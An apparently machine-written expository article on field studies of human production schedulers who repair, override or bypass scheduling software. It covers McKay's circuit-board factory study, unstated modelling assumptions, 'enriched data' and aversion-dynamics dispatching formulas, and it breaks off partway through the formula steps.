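# Field Studies of Factory Schedulers Working Around Scheduling Software

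## Production schedules and what scheduling software assumes

Production scheduling is deciding which job a factory runs on which machine, in what order and at what time. Graves (1981), in *A Review of Production Scheduling*, defined it more formally as allocating production resources over time to best meet a set of criteria. These criteria often conflict. For example, a factory that changes over its machines less often usually has to hold more stock. Mathematicians have studied how to compute good schedules since the 1950s, and software companies have sold scheduling programs for decades.

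Since the 1980s, a small number of researchers have gone into factories to see how people make schedules there. Kenneth McKay of the University of Waterloo in Canada and Vincent Wiers of Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands did much of this work, and their *The Human Factor in Planning and Scheduling* (2006) reviews it. The schedulers in these studies often did not follow a computer-made schedule exactly. Some repaired it by changing part of it, some overrode it by replacing one of its decisions with their own, and some bypassed it and scheduled without it. Whether they were right to do so depends partly on what the software computes and what its designers assumed.

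### Orders, machines and the people who schedule them

An order specifies a product, a quantity and a due date. To fill it, the factory carries out a series of operations, such as cutting, drilling and painting. The product's routing is its prescribed path through the machines, and each operation is a job for a machine. Different orders need the same machines, so someone has to decide which order waits. A machine also often needs a set-up between jobs, for instance to change a tool or clean out a color.

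According to Herrmann (2006), in the *Handbook of Production Scheduling*, foremen ran their shops and set the schedules until about 1890, when wider product ranges and larger plants made coordination too much for them. Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind scientific management, separated planning from execution and proposed a planning office. Henry Gantt, whose bar charts are still in use, wanted the foreman to receive an ordered list of jobs each day. He warned in 1916 that the most elegant schedules were useless if the shop ignored them, which he had seen happen. In the 1960s, the first computer systems for production scheduling printed a list much like Gantt's for each workstation, called a dispatch list.

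Today production scheduling involves three roles. The planner decides what to make over the coming weeks, the scheduler decides what runs where over the coming days, and the dispatcher decides what runs next. McKay and Wiers warn that job titles don't reliably show who does which. A supervisor who picks the next job from those waiting is dispatching, and in many cases one person does some of all three. The roles also differ in what their holders can change. A planner may be able to adjust staffing or demand. A scheduler can ask for overtime or chase a late delivery, but mostly has to work with the people, machines and materials already there.

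### How plans pass down to the machine

Material requirements planning (MRP), which spread with the computers of the 1970s, is the classic way of turning demand into work for the factory. It starts from the finished products that customers want, uses each product's parts list to work out which parts are needed, subtracts the stock, and counts back from the due date to find when work must start. Suppose a company needs 100 pumps at the end of week 10, has 40 pump housings in stock, and allows one week for assembly and three for casting. MRP then produces an order for 60 housings, to start at the end of week 6. The three weeks for casting are a fixed number in the database, however long the queue at the foundry is. In *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, MacCarthy (2006) lists fixed lead times among MRP's weaknesses and adds that MRP does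 not address the sequence of jobs on the shop floor.

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which keep a company's orders, stock and accounts in shared databases, mostly adopted the same logic. They give the planner what amounts to a long to-do list. Wiers and de Kok (2018), in *Designing, Selecting, Implementing and Using APS Systems*, point out that the planner still has to make sure that the tasks can be done, will be done and have been done.

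Advanced planning and scheduling (APS) systems, which came onto the market in the 1990s, are commercial software that builds plans and schedules from a company's order, stock and machine data. Wiers and de Kok define an APS system as having three parts: a model of the physical plant, an engine that immediately recalculates the plan after any change, and an interactive Gantt chart, with time along the top and a row for each machine. When the user drags a job to a later hour, the engine works out what happens to the jobs behind it. An optimizer, which searches for the schedule with the best score on a stated measure such as total lateness, is optional, so a factory can own an APS system and still schedule by hand in it. Wiers and de Kok call it a widespread misconception that an APS system is basically an algorithm for generating schedules, and they describe the use of algorithms on real scheduling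 problems as limited.

The levels of such a system use different models of the same factory. Kreipl, Dickersbach and Pinedo, two of them employees of the software company SAP, describe the usual arrangement in another chapter of the *Handbook*. At the top, a network planning module divides demand among the factories in blocks of time no shorter than a day. In their example, a machine has 1,000 units of capacity a day, each item uses 100, and customers want 45 items on a certain day. The module plans 10 items for that day, 10 for each of the three days before it, and the remaining 5 for the day before those. It doesn't sequence the work within a day, and it often uses simplified data that cover only the bottleneck operation or leave out set-ups that depend on the sequence. A production planning module then creates the factory's orders and calculates their start dates by working backward, usually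 as if capacity were unlimited. Finally, a scheduling module moves the orders until they fit the machines.

Ten items may fit into a day in the upper-level plan but not in the detailed schedule, because two of them need a color change that takes an hour. Kreipl and his co-authors accept that the two may differ a good deal, and they regard the two-step method as more than adequate in practice. Someone still has to deal with the difference, and in many plants the software did not. Herrmann cites a 1998 survey of hundreds of manufacturing facilities in which only 25% of the responding firms scheduled any of their operations within actual capacity limits. Staff typed in a good deal of the scheduling data by hand at 30% of the firms and all of it at 21%, and 43% of the firms produced a new schedule once a day. In a plant that schedules once a day, a delivery that fails at ten in the morning may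 not affect the computer's schedule until the next day.

Practice has since changed, but unevenly. *Efficient Data-Driven Production Scheduling in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes a tablet factory that moved from spreadsheets and wall boards to a commercial scheduling platform. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) reports that human operators using dispatching rules still dominate industrial practice. A dispatching rule picks the next job whenever a machine comes free, for example the one with the earliest due date.

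### The sequencing problem

Sequencing means choosing the order of jobs on given machines under given constraints. It is the part of scheduling that algorithms solve. In the simplest version there is one machine, and each job has a processing time, a due date and an hour at which its material arrives. A job starts when the previous job has finished and its own material is there, whichever comes later. Its lateness is

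lateness = max(0, finishing time − due date),

so that a job which finishes early scores zero and earns no credit. The task is to find the order with the smallest total.

In an invented example, job A needs 3 hours and is due at hour 3, job B needs 2 hours and is due at hour 6, and job C needs 4 hours and is due at hour 9. If all the material is on hand, the order A-B-C finishes the jobs at hours 3, 5 and 9, so none is late. The earliest-due-date rule gives the same order.

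Now the supplier's truck breaks down, and A's material will arrive only at hour 2. Three jobs have six possible orders:

| Order | A finishes (due 3) | B finishes (due 6) | C finishes (due 9) | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 5 | 7 | 11 | 5 hours |
| A-C-B | 5 | 11 | 9 | 7 hours |
| B-A-C | 5 | 2 | 9 | 2 hours |
| B-C-A | 9 | 2 | 6 | 6 hours |
| C-A-B | 7 | 9 | 4 | 7 hours |
| C-B-A | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 hours |

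A scheduler who has heard from the truck driver will put B first, because B fits exactly into the two hours when the machine would otherwise stand idle. An optimizer with the new arrival time in its data would also return B-A-C, so the scheduler's advantage here is having the information. The computer is far better at searching through possible orders. Ten jobs on one machine have 3,628,800 possible orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion. For many problems with several machines, an exact search takes too long even for a computer, so practical programs often return a good schedule that they cannot prove is the best.

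The schedule also depends on what the optimizer minimizes. If it minimizes the worst single delay instead of the total, A-B-C and B-A-C tie at 2 hours. The optimizer might keep the old order, which leaves three customers waiting instead of one. An experienced scheduler would probably call that a mistake, even though the program solved the problem as stated.

Suppose finally that the scheduler phones the customer for A, who agrees to take delivery at hour 5. With B-A-C, total lateness falls to zero. No search could have found such a schedule under the original due date, because A cannot finish before hour 5 if its material arrives at hour 2. The scheduler changed the problem by moving the due date, but also had to use the right sequence, since A-B-C with the new due date still leaves B one hour late and C two.

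Capacity can be negotiated as well as due dates. *Production Scheduling Theory*, an article that draws on consulting work in Australasia, argues that capacity is seldom fixed, because managers often negotiate for enough of it to make scheduling fairly easy. It also argues that the order of jobs seldom matters in plants where production takes less time than the planning period. If a plant promises delivery by the week and makes everything within a day or two, the order of Tuesday's jobs matters little to the customer. The article relies on consulting experience rather than a survey of factories, and its conclusion that scheduling theory is relevant in few settings may not carry over to plants with expensive set-ups and long queues. Still, it gives a reason to check how much the order of jobs mattered in a plant before comparing its scheduler with an optimizer.

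MacCarthy makes a related criticism of how theorists pose the problem. They start with a fixed set of jobs waiting for machines and do not ask where those jobs came from. In a factory, they come from a planning system that rolls its plan forward every day or week. If the planners have promised more than the machines can make, a better sequence may reduce the number of late jobs, but the underlying problem is too little capacity, which needs to be addressed at the planning level.

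### Ten assumptions

McKay and Wiers set out four conditions that make a sequence feasible by the usual mathematical standard. Each machine must receive only work it can do, and no more at once than it can handle. It must receive work only when it is available. Operations must follow the required order. No job may start before it is available to be worked on. In the example, a schedule that starts A at hour 0 fails the last condition only if somebody has entered A's late arrival. If the old arrival time is still in the database, the schedule passes all four tests even though it is impossible on the shop floor.

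Beyond these explicit conditions, McKay and Wiers found ten unstated assumptions in mathematical formulations of scheduling. They concern the facts in the model, the goals, the calendar, the production process, and how machines and work affect each other.

| Subject | Assumption | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The relatively few facts in the model capture the main features of the problem. | The only fitter who can mount a certain die is away until Thursday, and the database has no field for this. |
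| Goals | The measure of a good schedule stays the same over the whole period. | The plant manager wants few set-ups until the 28th, and after that wants orders shipped before the month closes. |
| Goals | Work can be late. | The ship sails at six, and goods that arrive at seven are of no use to the customer. |
| Calendar | The constraints stay the same over the whole period. | On Wednesday the power company limits the plant to one furnace at a time. |
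| Calendar | Mondays, shifts, holidays and seasons make no difference. | A molding line turns out more scrap on Monday mornings, while it warms up. |
| Calendar | Once the crew has learned the work, a machine's capability and output do not depend on time. | A grinder slows down as its wheel wears. |
| Process | Routings and processing requirements do not depend on circumstances. | In humid weather, painted panels need a second pass through the dryer. |
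| Process | Operations, routings and quantities do not change in response to events on the floor. | A fifth of a batch comes out defective, and the scheduler adds a repair step and a small extra batch. |
| Machines and work | The work does not cause problems for the machine. | A run of gritty castings puts a lathe out of alignment. |
| Machines and work | The condition of the machine does not affect the work. | A lathe just back from repair spoils its first precision parts. |

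The more of these assumptions fail in a factory, the harder it is for software to produce a schedule that people can carry out. Either a programmer adds logic to the model or a person steps in. McKay and Wiers offer the ten assumptions as observations about the literature and do not count how often each one fails, so the list can help locate problems in a particular plant but cannot rank them.

Better modeling can fix several of these assumptions. If somebody measures the Monday scrap or the wear on the grinding wheel, a programmer can add the figures to the model. *APEX* (2026), a paper on software agents that assist with scheduling, reviews recent models that cover requirements beyond the choice of machine and sequence, and notes that interactions between requirements can overturn conclusions from a simpler model. For the tablet factory, *Efficient Data-Driven Production Scheduling in Pharmaceutical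 Manufacturing* adds the site's own calendars and cleaning times drawn from plant data, but the factory still schedules from a snapshot of released orders, and jobs there follow fixed routings. Wiers and de Kok say that when an APS system uses a mathematical model to generate a plan, the model is deterministic, meaning it treats every time and quantity as a single known number.

MacCarthy gives two reasons against trying to specify all of a factory's constraints at the outset. The extra constraints might enormously increase the computation required, and in a changing plant nobody can predict conditions and resources in enough detail when the program generates the schedule. The second reason is stronger because faster computers would not solve the problem. It applies above all to the assumption that the facts in the model are sufficient. Some facts matter for only one job on one shift, such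 as a crew's attitude, which a scheduler may take into account. The need for such a fact would have passed by the time a programmer had added a field for it.

McKay and Wiers accept that some settings, such as process plants and highly automated work cells, are stable enough for people to follow a computed sequence without changing it. A schedule also only has to hold for the period in which changing it costs extra. If a plant can swap tomorrow's jobs at no extra cost, only today's sequence needs to be right, and software that is reliable for one day is enough. But McKay and Wiers found that in job shops where plans for the immediate future change every half hour or so, the goals and constraints changed almost as quickly.

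### Why a scheduler rejects a plan

According to McKay and Wiers, schedulers have two grounds for rejecting all or part of a computer-made plan. It may be impossible to carry out, which is a yes-or-no matter, or it may be possible but a poor use of the firm's resources. In the example, starting A at hour 0 is impossible. Waiting for the material and then running A-B-C is possible, but a scheduler who wants low total lateness will reject it in favor of B-A-C.

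An outside observer can fairly easily check a claim that a plan is impossible, for example by walking to the rack and seeing that the material is not there. A claim that a plan is undesirable is harder to judge, because it may reflect knowledge the software lacks, a goal nobody entered, habit, or a wish to keep a particular supervisor happy.

McKay and Wiers also suggest measuring the quality of the computer's starting plan by the share of it that the scheduler accepts. They report that schedulers at one field site began each day by deleting the software's plan and starting again by hand, which puts the share at zero. A reliable automated work cell that runs its computed sequence unchanged might be at 100%. Between these extremes, the share depends on what one counts. If a scheduler changes A-B-C to B-A-C, only one of the three jobs keeps its place, so the share is a third. Counted by pairs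 of jobs, the share is two thirds, because A and B are reversed but both still come before C. The measure also reflects the scheduler's judgment rather than the factory's deliveries, so a poor plan can score well if, for example, a scheduler with only ten minutes before the morning meeting accepts it whole.

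## The circuit board factory study

Researchers have to watch schedulers work to learn why they reject or rebuild a plan. McKay began with a series of short case studies of the scheduling task, which led to his 1987 master's thesis at Waterloo. He and his colleagues were interested in open job shops. In a job shop, different orders take different routes through the machines, and an open job shop works to customers' orders instead of making goods for stock. In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*, McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott (1988) used a preliminary field study to argue that scheduling theory did not describe these shops. They criticized both operations research, which applies mathematics to management decisions, and the artificial intelligence of the time. They wrote that both approaches applied only to situations that were basically static and behaved like the models.

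The founders of the theory had already admitted much of this. In their textbook *Theory of Scheduling* (1967), Conway, Maxwell and Miller wrote that the problem they studied ignored changes and considered only the sequence. They called it unrealistic in the sense that it matched no individual factory exactly, though it approximated many. They offered their results as information for someone who would also use judgment and other data. McKay and Black (2006), in *Aversion Dynamics*, quote the passage and add that Conway and Maxwell kept repeating the warning between 1988 and 1998. Both sides agreed that the model left things out, and the open question was how much that mattered.

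McKay and Black argue that much of the trouble in a factory is predictable, either in when it starts or in what follows from it. A scheduler who can tell that one job on one machine is likely to go wrong can protect that job and leave the others alone. For random trouble that the model leaves out, such as a machine failure caused by lightning, they accept keeping the simple model and adding general protection, for example by starting all work a day earlier, holding safety stock or adding a shift.

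The short case studies also found that schedulers spent a large part of their time anticipating problems and arranging special sequences of work to deal with them. McKay, Buzacott and Safayeni called the scheduler's knowledge of uncertainty "the missing link" in the title of a 1989 conference paper. In the *Handbook of Production Scheduling*, McKay and Wiers trace several observations to the field research of that period: schedulers coped with goals that were incomplete, wrong or out of date, negotiated with operators, customers and suppliers, and filled in missing information from experience. These observations describe what schedulers did and include no measured comparison with a program on the same jobs.

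### Six months at a time

For his doctoral thesis, completed at Waterloo in 1992, McKay carried out two six-month field studies that focused on how schedulers recognize and respond to expected trouble. Most field studies of schedulers have been much shorter, and McKay and Wiers give one or two weeks per factory as an example. The longer stay matters because a plant may change a supplier or upgrade a machine only once in several months, and a visitor who comes for a week will probably see neither the change nor the scheduler's response.

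McKay and his colleagues later described one of the sites, a factory that made printed circuit boards, in *‘Common sense’ realities of planning and scheduling in printed circuit board production* (1995). The industry was hard to plan for because its placement machines, which put electronic components on the boards, changed frequently as the technology developed, and so did the processes, line layouts, materials, staff and pattern of demand.

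McKay used a task analysis, which breaks a person's work into separate decisions, to identify the decisions people made in response to uncertainty. The 1995 article compares the formal scheduling practices with the informal ones and describes how the scheduler dealt with instability. It uses "instability" to mean the state of a factory when something changes, whether expected or not. Examples include a machine failure and a new company policy that everybody has known about for weeks.

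The formal system was hierarchical production planning, in which each level of management sets limits for the one below. For example, planners might decide that a line will build 5,000 boards this month, a second level would divide them into weeks, and the scheduler would fit each week's boards onto the machines. The higher levels work with totals and averages, and are assumed to know what is best for the lower ones. McKay and Wiers describe this structure in their account of the study and mention no optimizer. The study therefore shows what a scheduler added to formal plans and ordinary factory data, but it can't show how often he would have overridden an optimizer's schedule or whether he would have been right to.

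According to McKay and Black, the originators of hierarchical planning had stable mass production in mind, and McKay's fieldwork showed that it suited fast-changing industries poorly. In some of the factories he studied, management constrained the lower levels so tightly that people could make only routine decisions, and the staff felt that things were out of control. In others, planners and schedulers had more freedom to make decisions. They watched for signs of change and adjusted both their decisions and how they made them. Because this was not an experiment, other differences between the factories may have affected how calm they were.

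McKay turned the looser arrangement into a proposal for an "agile" version of hierarchical planning. Lower levels would have more authority and could use their detailed knowledge to guide and even constrain the levels above. Higher levels would pay attention when a lower level had to relax a rule, and all levels would keep learning which causes led to which effects. In the invented example, a scheduler who knows that a new placement machine will run badly for its first week could get the planners to lower that week's share of the 5,000 boards.

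### Routine decisions and exceptions

To separate the scheduler's judgment from routine work, McKay divided decisions into mechanical and non-mechanical ones. A decision was mechanical if the scheduler blindly applied a rule to typical manufacturing data, such as due dates, release dates, processing times, set-up times and the basic capabilities of the machines. A computer could be expected to make such a decision. Non-mechanical decisions were exceptions to the routine rules, and they required human judgment and further information about the work or its circumstances. McKay analyzed how the scheduler had detected and responded to threats in these decisions.

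This way of coding compares the scheduler with an imagined computer that has the data typical of its time, so the boundary between exceptions and mechanical decisions moves as the data improve. If a scheduler delays a job because a new operator starts on Thursday, the decision counts as an exception in a plant that keeps its staff rota on a wall. It could become mechanical once the rota is in the scheduling database and somebody has written a rule for new operators.

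A mechanical schedule also doesn't prove that the scheduler lacks judgment. McKay and Black observed three reasons for such schedules. Some schedulers were new and saw nothing beyond the basic data. Others knew more, but management had ordered them to follow fixed rules. A third group had given up because nobody followed their schedules or because other people kept changing them. The sequence looked the same in all three cases, so a researcher with only the printed schedules could not have told a beginner from a discouraged expert.

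The best-described exceptions come from a scheduler called Ralph, whom McKay studied for six months. McKay and Black do not name his factory. In one situation they describe, a plant that normally makes things just in time, counting back from the due date, has a large order due on the last day of the month. The job takes two days, and the plant last made this part six months ago. Ordinary scheduling software would probably release the job two days before the end of the month.

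Ralph would not have done that. He thought many things might have changed since the last run, and that together they made trouble likely enough to justify a precaution. He could start the whole job early, leaving time to replace the material and begin again if the first run failed. If new material took eight days to arrive, he would have to start at least twelve days before the due date, to allow for two runs of two days each and the wait in between. Or he could make a small batch early to see whether everything worked, and run the full batch at the end of the month. Starting the whole job early means holding finished goods for longer if all goes well, while making a small batch first requires an extra set-up.

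At the one site studied, about 10% of Ralph's daily decisions concerned future risks and precautions against them. His exceptions as a whole may have been more common, because a decision can need judgment without involving a future risk. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much the risk decisions mattered. McKay and Black report that these decisions anchored the overall plan and broke the remaining problem into smaller pieces.

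For example, ten jobs on one machine can run in 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose that the scheduler puts a delicate job fifth so that it runs while an experienced crew is on shift, and that delivery times determine which four jobs go before it. Those four jobs have 24 possible orders and the five later ones have 120, which leaves 2,880 orders in total. Together, the exception and the delivery times have removed more than 99.9% of the possibilities, and a simple rule may be good enough for choosing among the rest. If the scheduler is wrong about the delicate job, however, he may have ruled out the best schedules.

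The scheduler at the circuit board factory used more than one hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to anticipate problems and take precautions. McKay and Black sort the rules from the field studies into a few kinds. Some were ways of working during rapid change, some were special sequences that reduced a risk, and some created extra small batches to test for a risk. The scheduler applied a rule only when he noticed a particular threat, such as a machine just back from repair, and stopped when the threat had passed. Schedulers usually explained these decisions by comparing them with the other things they could have done.

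McKay and Black also met schedulers who, unlike Ralph, did not look ahead, treated all trouble as random and simply reacted. They write that McKay's thesis showed that when a situation called for exceptions and nobody made them, the results were costly, ineffective and chaotic. They also say that not everything a scheduler does is right or good. A precaution against trouble that never comes still uses stock or machine time, and the scheduler usually will not find out whether it was necessary.

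### Changing the problem

A mathematical model takes the machines, orders and set-up times as given, but the scheduler at the circuit board factory tried to influence all of them. McKay and Wiers write that he did not accept the current situation as fate and that he tried to change, among other things, the amount and allocation of capacity, the amount of customer demand, and the technical characteristics of machines. *Scheduling in the Real World* (van der Krogt, Little and Simonis, 2009), which summarises this fieldwork and later studies by Wiers, adds that schedulers tried to change short-term capacity, what the factory was about to ship, and the tools and fixtures on the machines. Van der Krogt and his co-authors, who at University College Cork built scheduling systems for companies, conclude that the scheduler anticipates and solves problems as well as sequencing jobs.

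To increase capacity, a scheduler can ask for overtime or borrow an operator from another line, which might give a machine that was full on Wednesday four more hours. To influence demand, he might persuade a customer to take half of an order this week and half the next. These changes often require somebody else's consent, so what the scheduler can do depends on whom he knows and what he can offer them. MacCarthy lists the scheduler's information network among the main findings of the 1995 study.

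The set-up case shows most clearly how such a change can matter more than the sequence. A placement machine takes components from reels, and the operator has to swap reels when the next board needs different parts. In an invented example, boards A and B need 40 reels each and share 30 of them, so switching boards means swapping ten reels, which takes 20 minutes. Running two batches of each board in the order A-B-A-B requires three switches, or 60 minutes. An optimizer given the set-up times would find A-A-B-B, which requires one switch and 20 minutes. But if the machine has room for 60 reels, the scheduler can ask the technicians to mount all 50 different reels at once, and the batches can then run in any order without swapping reels.

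A programmer could add the choice of reels to the model, and the optimizer might then find the same answer, but somebody first has to notice that the reels are a choice. If the database holds a set-up time of 20 minutes between A and B, the optimizer treats that time as fixed.

### Four schedules at once

The scheduler at the circuit board factory kept several schedules for the same work. McKay and Wiers list four:

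| Schedule | Who saw or heard it |
|---|---|
| Political | Everyone; it was "for the world to see" |
| Optimistic | The production line, which heard it by word of mouth |
| Realistic | McKay and Wiers name no audience |
| Idealistic | McKay and Wiers name no audience |

The study doesn't describe what each schedule contained, but an invented example shows how the four could differ. Management has promised a customer 400 boards by Friday, so the political schedule has them finished on Friday. The scheduler knows that a shipment of components is likely to be late, so his realistic date is Monday. The idealistic date is Wednesday, when the boards could be ready if every machine ran perfectly and all the components were there. He tells the line to finish by Thursday, hoping that this will get the boards done by Friday.

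The political schedule avoids conflict with people who have made a promise and do not want to discuss it yet. The realistic one lets the scheduler book a truck for the right day, and the idealistic one gives him a baseline for measuring losses. The optimistic one puts some pressure on the operators, though it will probably stop working if they learn that a Thursday deadline always means Friday. MacCarthy says that political reality required the multiple schedules, and his list of the study's findings includes the effect of performance criteria on the scheduler's behavior. A scheduler whose manager judges him by the number of orders planned on time has a reason to leave Friday on the official schedule for as long as he can.

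McKay and Wiers say they have found several schedules in every factory they have been involved in. This claim rests on their own broad experience, and they don't say how many factories it covers. If it holds generally, it is a problem for anyone who measures scheduling from company records. In the example, the boards are three days late by the political schedule and exactly on time by the realistic one. A researcher who asks how much of a computer's plan the scheduler accepted will also get different answers depending on which schedule he compares with the plan.

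Scheduling software has the same problem. A company database normally has one field for the planned finishing date. If the scheduler enters Friday, the software will reserve the packing station on the wrong day. If he enters Monday, the sales department can see that he expects to miss the promise, and he may have to defend a forecast he wanted to keep private until the components arrived. Software could easily store four dates, but the political schedule only works if its readers cannot also open the realistic one.

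### The crew's attitude and the worker's drinking

McKay used the term "enriched data" for the extra information that schedulers use but factory databases do not normally hold, such as a crew's attitude or a machine's recent repair. In his thesis, he analyzed what information the scheduler had used to arrive at a feasible schedule when the usual assumptions of the mathematical models failed. A programmer could in principle have encoded much of this information and added it to the algorithms, but about 30% of it was not easy to computerize, or not easy to computerize legally.

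In the first of two examples from McKay and Wiers, the scheduler knew something about a crew's attitude during training. This affected only one decision in the period he was scheduling, about one job on one shift of one day, but it was important enough that he had to put that job in a particular place in the schedule.

McKay and Wiers concede that an analyst can say in hindsight that the fact could have been programmed, but by then the analyst knows which fact mattered. Beforehand, the company would have had to decide to record attitudes in training, along with everything else about its crews that might matter for a job someday. Somebody would have had to keep all those entries up to date, though most would never change a schedule. The scheduler avoided this work because he picked up the fact in the course of his work and recognized its importance when the job came up.

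An easier solution is to record the decision without the reason. Van der Krogt and his colleagues recommend that scheduling tools let the user fix parts of a schedule that must not change. The scheduler could then place the job on the shift he wanted, without entering the fact about the crew, and an optimizer could arrange everything else around it. But the software could not react when that fact stopped being true. If the crew's shift moved to Thursday, the job would stay where the scheduler put it until he remembered to move it.

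In the second example, the scheduler wanted to keep a worker with an alcohol problem away from any critical job. McKay and Wiers say that a programmer could encode this too, but that it might lead to trouble with personnel rules and to lawsuits. They treat this mainly as a legal obstacle, but it is also an ethical one. The information concerns a person's health and may rest on gossip. Once it is in a database, people who don't need it can read it, and it can stay there long after the worker has recovered, though the worker may never learn that it exists.

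Leaving the fact out of the database does not make the treatment fair, because the scheduler still acts on it. The worker may miss out on skilled work or overtime and cannot contest an unrecorded decision. If the suspicion is wrong, nobody will correct it. The scheduler's solution also protects the critical orders but does little for safety, since a person who has been drinking can get hurt at a machine that makes unimportant parts. A supervisor or company doctor is better placed to handle that risk, and could tell the scheduler only who is cleared for which work this week.

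A neutral-looking field would not solve the problem either. The company could give each operator a reliability score and let the optimizer assign critical jobs to those with the highest scores. But if supervisors set the scores from their impressions, the database would still record the worker's drinking indirectly, as a low score. Van der Krogt and colleagues mention preferences based on workers' perceived reliability as an example of the constraints that real factories want and researchers leave out. A score based on measured scrap could at least be checked, but it can also mislead, for instance if one operator always gets the oldest machine.

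### What is left of the 30%

The 30% figure comes from a case study and is a share of the data that the scheduler used to fill the gaps, so it doesn't mean that 30% of scheduling decisions are beyond a computer. It also can't be multiplied by Ralph's 10%, which is a share of decisions, to conclude that software would fail on 3% of decisions. A fact that mattered once, such as the crew's attitude, can also affect a schedule more than one that the scheduler uses every day.

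The figure also depends on the technology of 1992. Fourteen years later, McKay and Black went through the risks that a production control system could reasonably cover. The easiest are planned changes with a known date, such as a machine upgrade, a new supplier or a change of crew. Most modern manufacturing systems hold these in their material, routing or maintenance records, and a program could assume that output will be uncertain for a shift or two afterward. A change that the plant only knows will come some time next month is harder, because the usual field accepts a single date and the company would have to add a way to enter a range. The program could then start sensitive jobs somewhat early, so that they can wait if they collide with the change. A program cannot plan for a sudden breakdown, but a real-time tool can react to one, for example by running a cheap part first on a machine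 that has just come back into use.

With historical data, a program could take over part of Ralph's reasoning about the part last made six months ago. McKay and Black suggest looking at what has changed since the last run. The risk is perhaps low if the machines and crew are the same, and higher if the plant has upgraded the machine, changed suppliers and put a different operator on the job. A few changes might call for one small extra batch a week ahead, and many changes for two or three test runs beginning several weeks before the main batch. These are proposals for research, and the numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a decision that needed an experienced scheduler in 1992 may now need only linked records and a sensible rule.

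In later industrial projects, the software also lacked facts that nobody had told the programmers. Van der Krogt and his colleagues found that users often pointed out errors in an early prototype's schedules that arose because the users had forgotten to mention a constraint. One of their projects involved a factory that made contact lenses in two steps, first the molds and then the lenses. A mold had to stabilize before use and then slowly degraded, so the second step had to fall within a certain window of time after the first. Standard job-shop algorithms could not guarantee that, so the researchers wrote one that could. The standard model had left out this time window, but it was easy to record.

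Some of what a scheduler supplies is a correction to existing data. Van der Krogt and his colleagues note that human schedulers recognize wrong or missing entries when they take data from the order system and make up for them from their own knowledge. If the database lists a job at 40 minutes and everyone on the floor knows it takes 90, the plant needs someone to fix that entry, or a machine that reports its own times, rather than a new database field.

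Truck dispatching offers a comparison from outside the factory. In *Human Aspects of Scheduling*, Boasson (2007) describes a 2002 study in which Powell and his colleagues tried to run a new routing system alongside the one dispatchers already used, to compare its performance with the dispatchers' own. The comparison failed because the dispatchers did not seem to enter everything they knew. Powell concluded that their information was too intricate to enter effectively. That may be right, but the dispatchers may instead have had no time to type it in, or may have preferred to keep it to themselves while competing with a computer. Better software could help if they lacked time, but probably not if they were withholding information.

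The enriched data therefore include facts with very different prospects:

| Kind of fact | Example | What would make it usable by software |
|---|---|---|
| A planned change | The plant will upgrade a machine on the 15th, or some time next month | Links to existing records, and a field for a range of dates |
| A difference from the last run | The supplier and the operator are new since the plant last made the part | Production history joined to supplier and staff records |
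| A constraint nobody mentioned | A mold is usable only for a certain time | A prototype schedule that the users can criticize |
| A wrong entry | A job takes 90 minutes instead of 40 | Measured times |
| A fact that matters once | A crew had a certain attitude during training | A way to fix the job in place without giving the reason |
| A private fact | A worker has an alcohol problem | At most, a list of who is cleared for which job |
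| A tactical fact | The scheduler does not believe the official date | Assurance that the date will not be used against him |

The first four rows mostly require effort, and better records and cheaper computing have made them easier since 1992. Programs that can read shift notes and messages may have made the fifth easier too, if somebody writes the fact down. The last two differ because recording the fact harms or exposes someone. A plant that computerized everything else would still have to decide who may know these facts and who may act on them.

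## Turning a scheduler's rule about risky machines into an algorithm

Morton, Ramnath and colleagues (2000), a group that included McKay, reported that real schedulers avoid running rare and expensive jobs on a machine immediately after repair or preventive maintenance. McKay, Black and Messimer (2005) explain that a repair or an upgrade can leave a machine unstable for one or more shifts. Schedulers therefore run cheap or sturdy jobs first and bring back the valuable ones once the machine has proved stable.

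McKay noticed the habit in his fieldwork and, in the early 1990s, took it to Thomas Morton, a scheduling theorist at Carnegie Mellon University. They and several later colleagues wrote it and some related habits as formulas that a computer could apply. They named this research aversion dynamics. A scheduler's aversion to a machine is strongest just after a disturbance and fades as the machine settles.

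### Two jobs after a repair

An invented example shows what the habit costs and saves. Jobs X and Y each take 2 hours on a machine that technicians have just repaired. Each hour until a job is finished costs the plant 10 for X and 1 for Y. The machine has a 30% chance of spoiling the first job it runs. A spoiled job takes 2 more hours and wastes material worth 100 for X or 5 for Y. After the first job, the machine is stable.

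| Expected values | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|
| X finishes at hour | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Y finishes at hour | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Delay cost of X | 26.0 | 46.0 |
| Delay cost of Y | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Scrap cost | 30.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 60.6 | 50.1 |

On a sound machine, the delay cost would be 24 with X first and 42 with Y first, a difference of 18. The two hours that may be lost don't affect the choice, because they hold up both jobs whichever goes first. But running Y first reduces the expected scrap cost by 28.5, which is more than the 18 it adds in delay, so the cautious order has the lower expected total cost.

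It stops being the better choice when the difference in scrap cost falls below 60, since 30% of 60 is 18. If X's material were worth 60 instead of 100, the difference would be 55 and X should go first. The choice also depends on the risk. With the original scrap costs, the two orders break even at about 19%, so a scheduler who guesses 30% when the true risk is 15% will choose the wrong order.

### The priority formula

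The first formula, called Averse-1, modifies a dispatching rule from Morton and Rachamadugu (1982), in *Myopic Heuristics for the Single Machine Weighted Tardiness Problem*. The aim is to minimize weighted lateness on one machine, which is each job's lateness multiplied by a weight for its importance, added up over all jobs. Simple rules work at the extremes. If every job will be late anyway, the best order puts the jobs with the highest weight per hour of processing first. If some order can get every job done on time, the earliest-due-date rule finds one. For the cases in between, Morton and Rachamadugu worked out when swapping two neighboring jobs would help, and derived a priority from that:

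priority = (w / p) × exp(−S / (k × average p))

Here w is the job's weight, p is its processing time, and S is its slack, the time left before it must start to meet its due date. A job with no slack gets the full priority of w / p, and priority falls toward zero as slack grows. The number k sets how quickly it falls, and values between 0.5 and 2 worked well in pilot studies.

Averse-1 lowers this priority for jobs that the disturbance threatens. In the version that McKay and Black give, the calculation runs as follows whenever the machine comes free:

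1. Estimate each job's extra processing time: extra = p × τ × exp(−α × hours since the disturbance). The number τ is the job's sensitivity, and α is the speed at which the machine recovers.
2. Work out the extra time as a share of the job's total time: share = extra / (p + extra).
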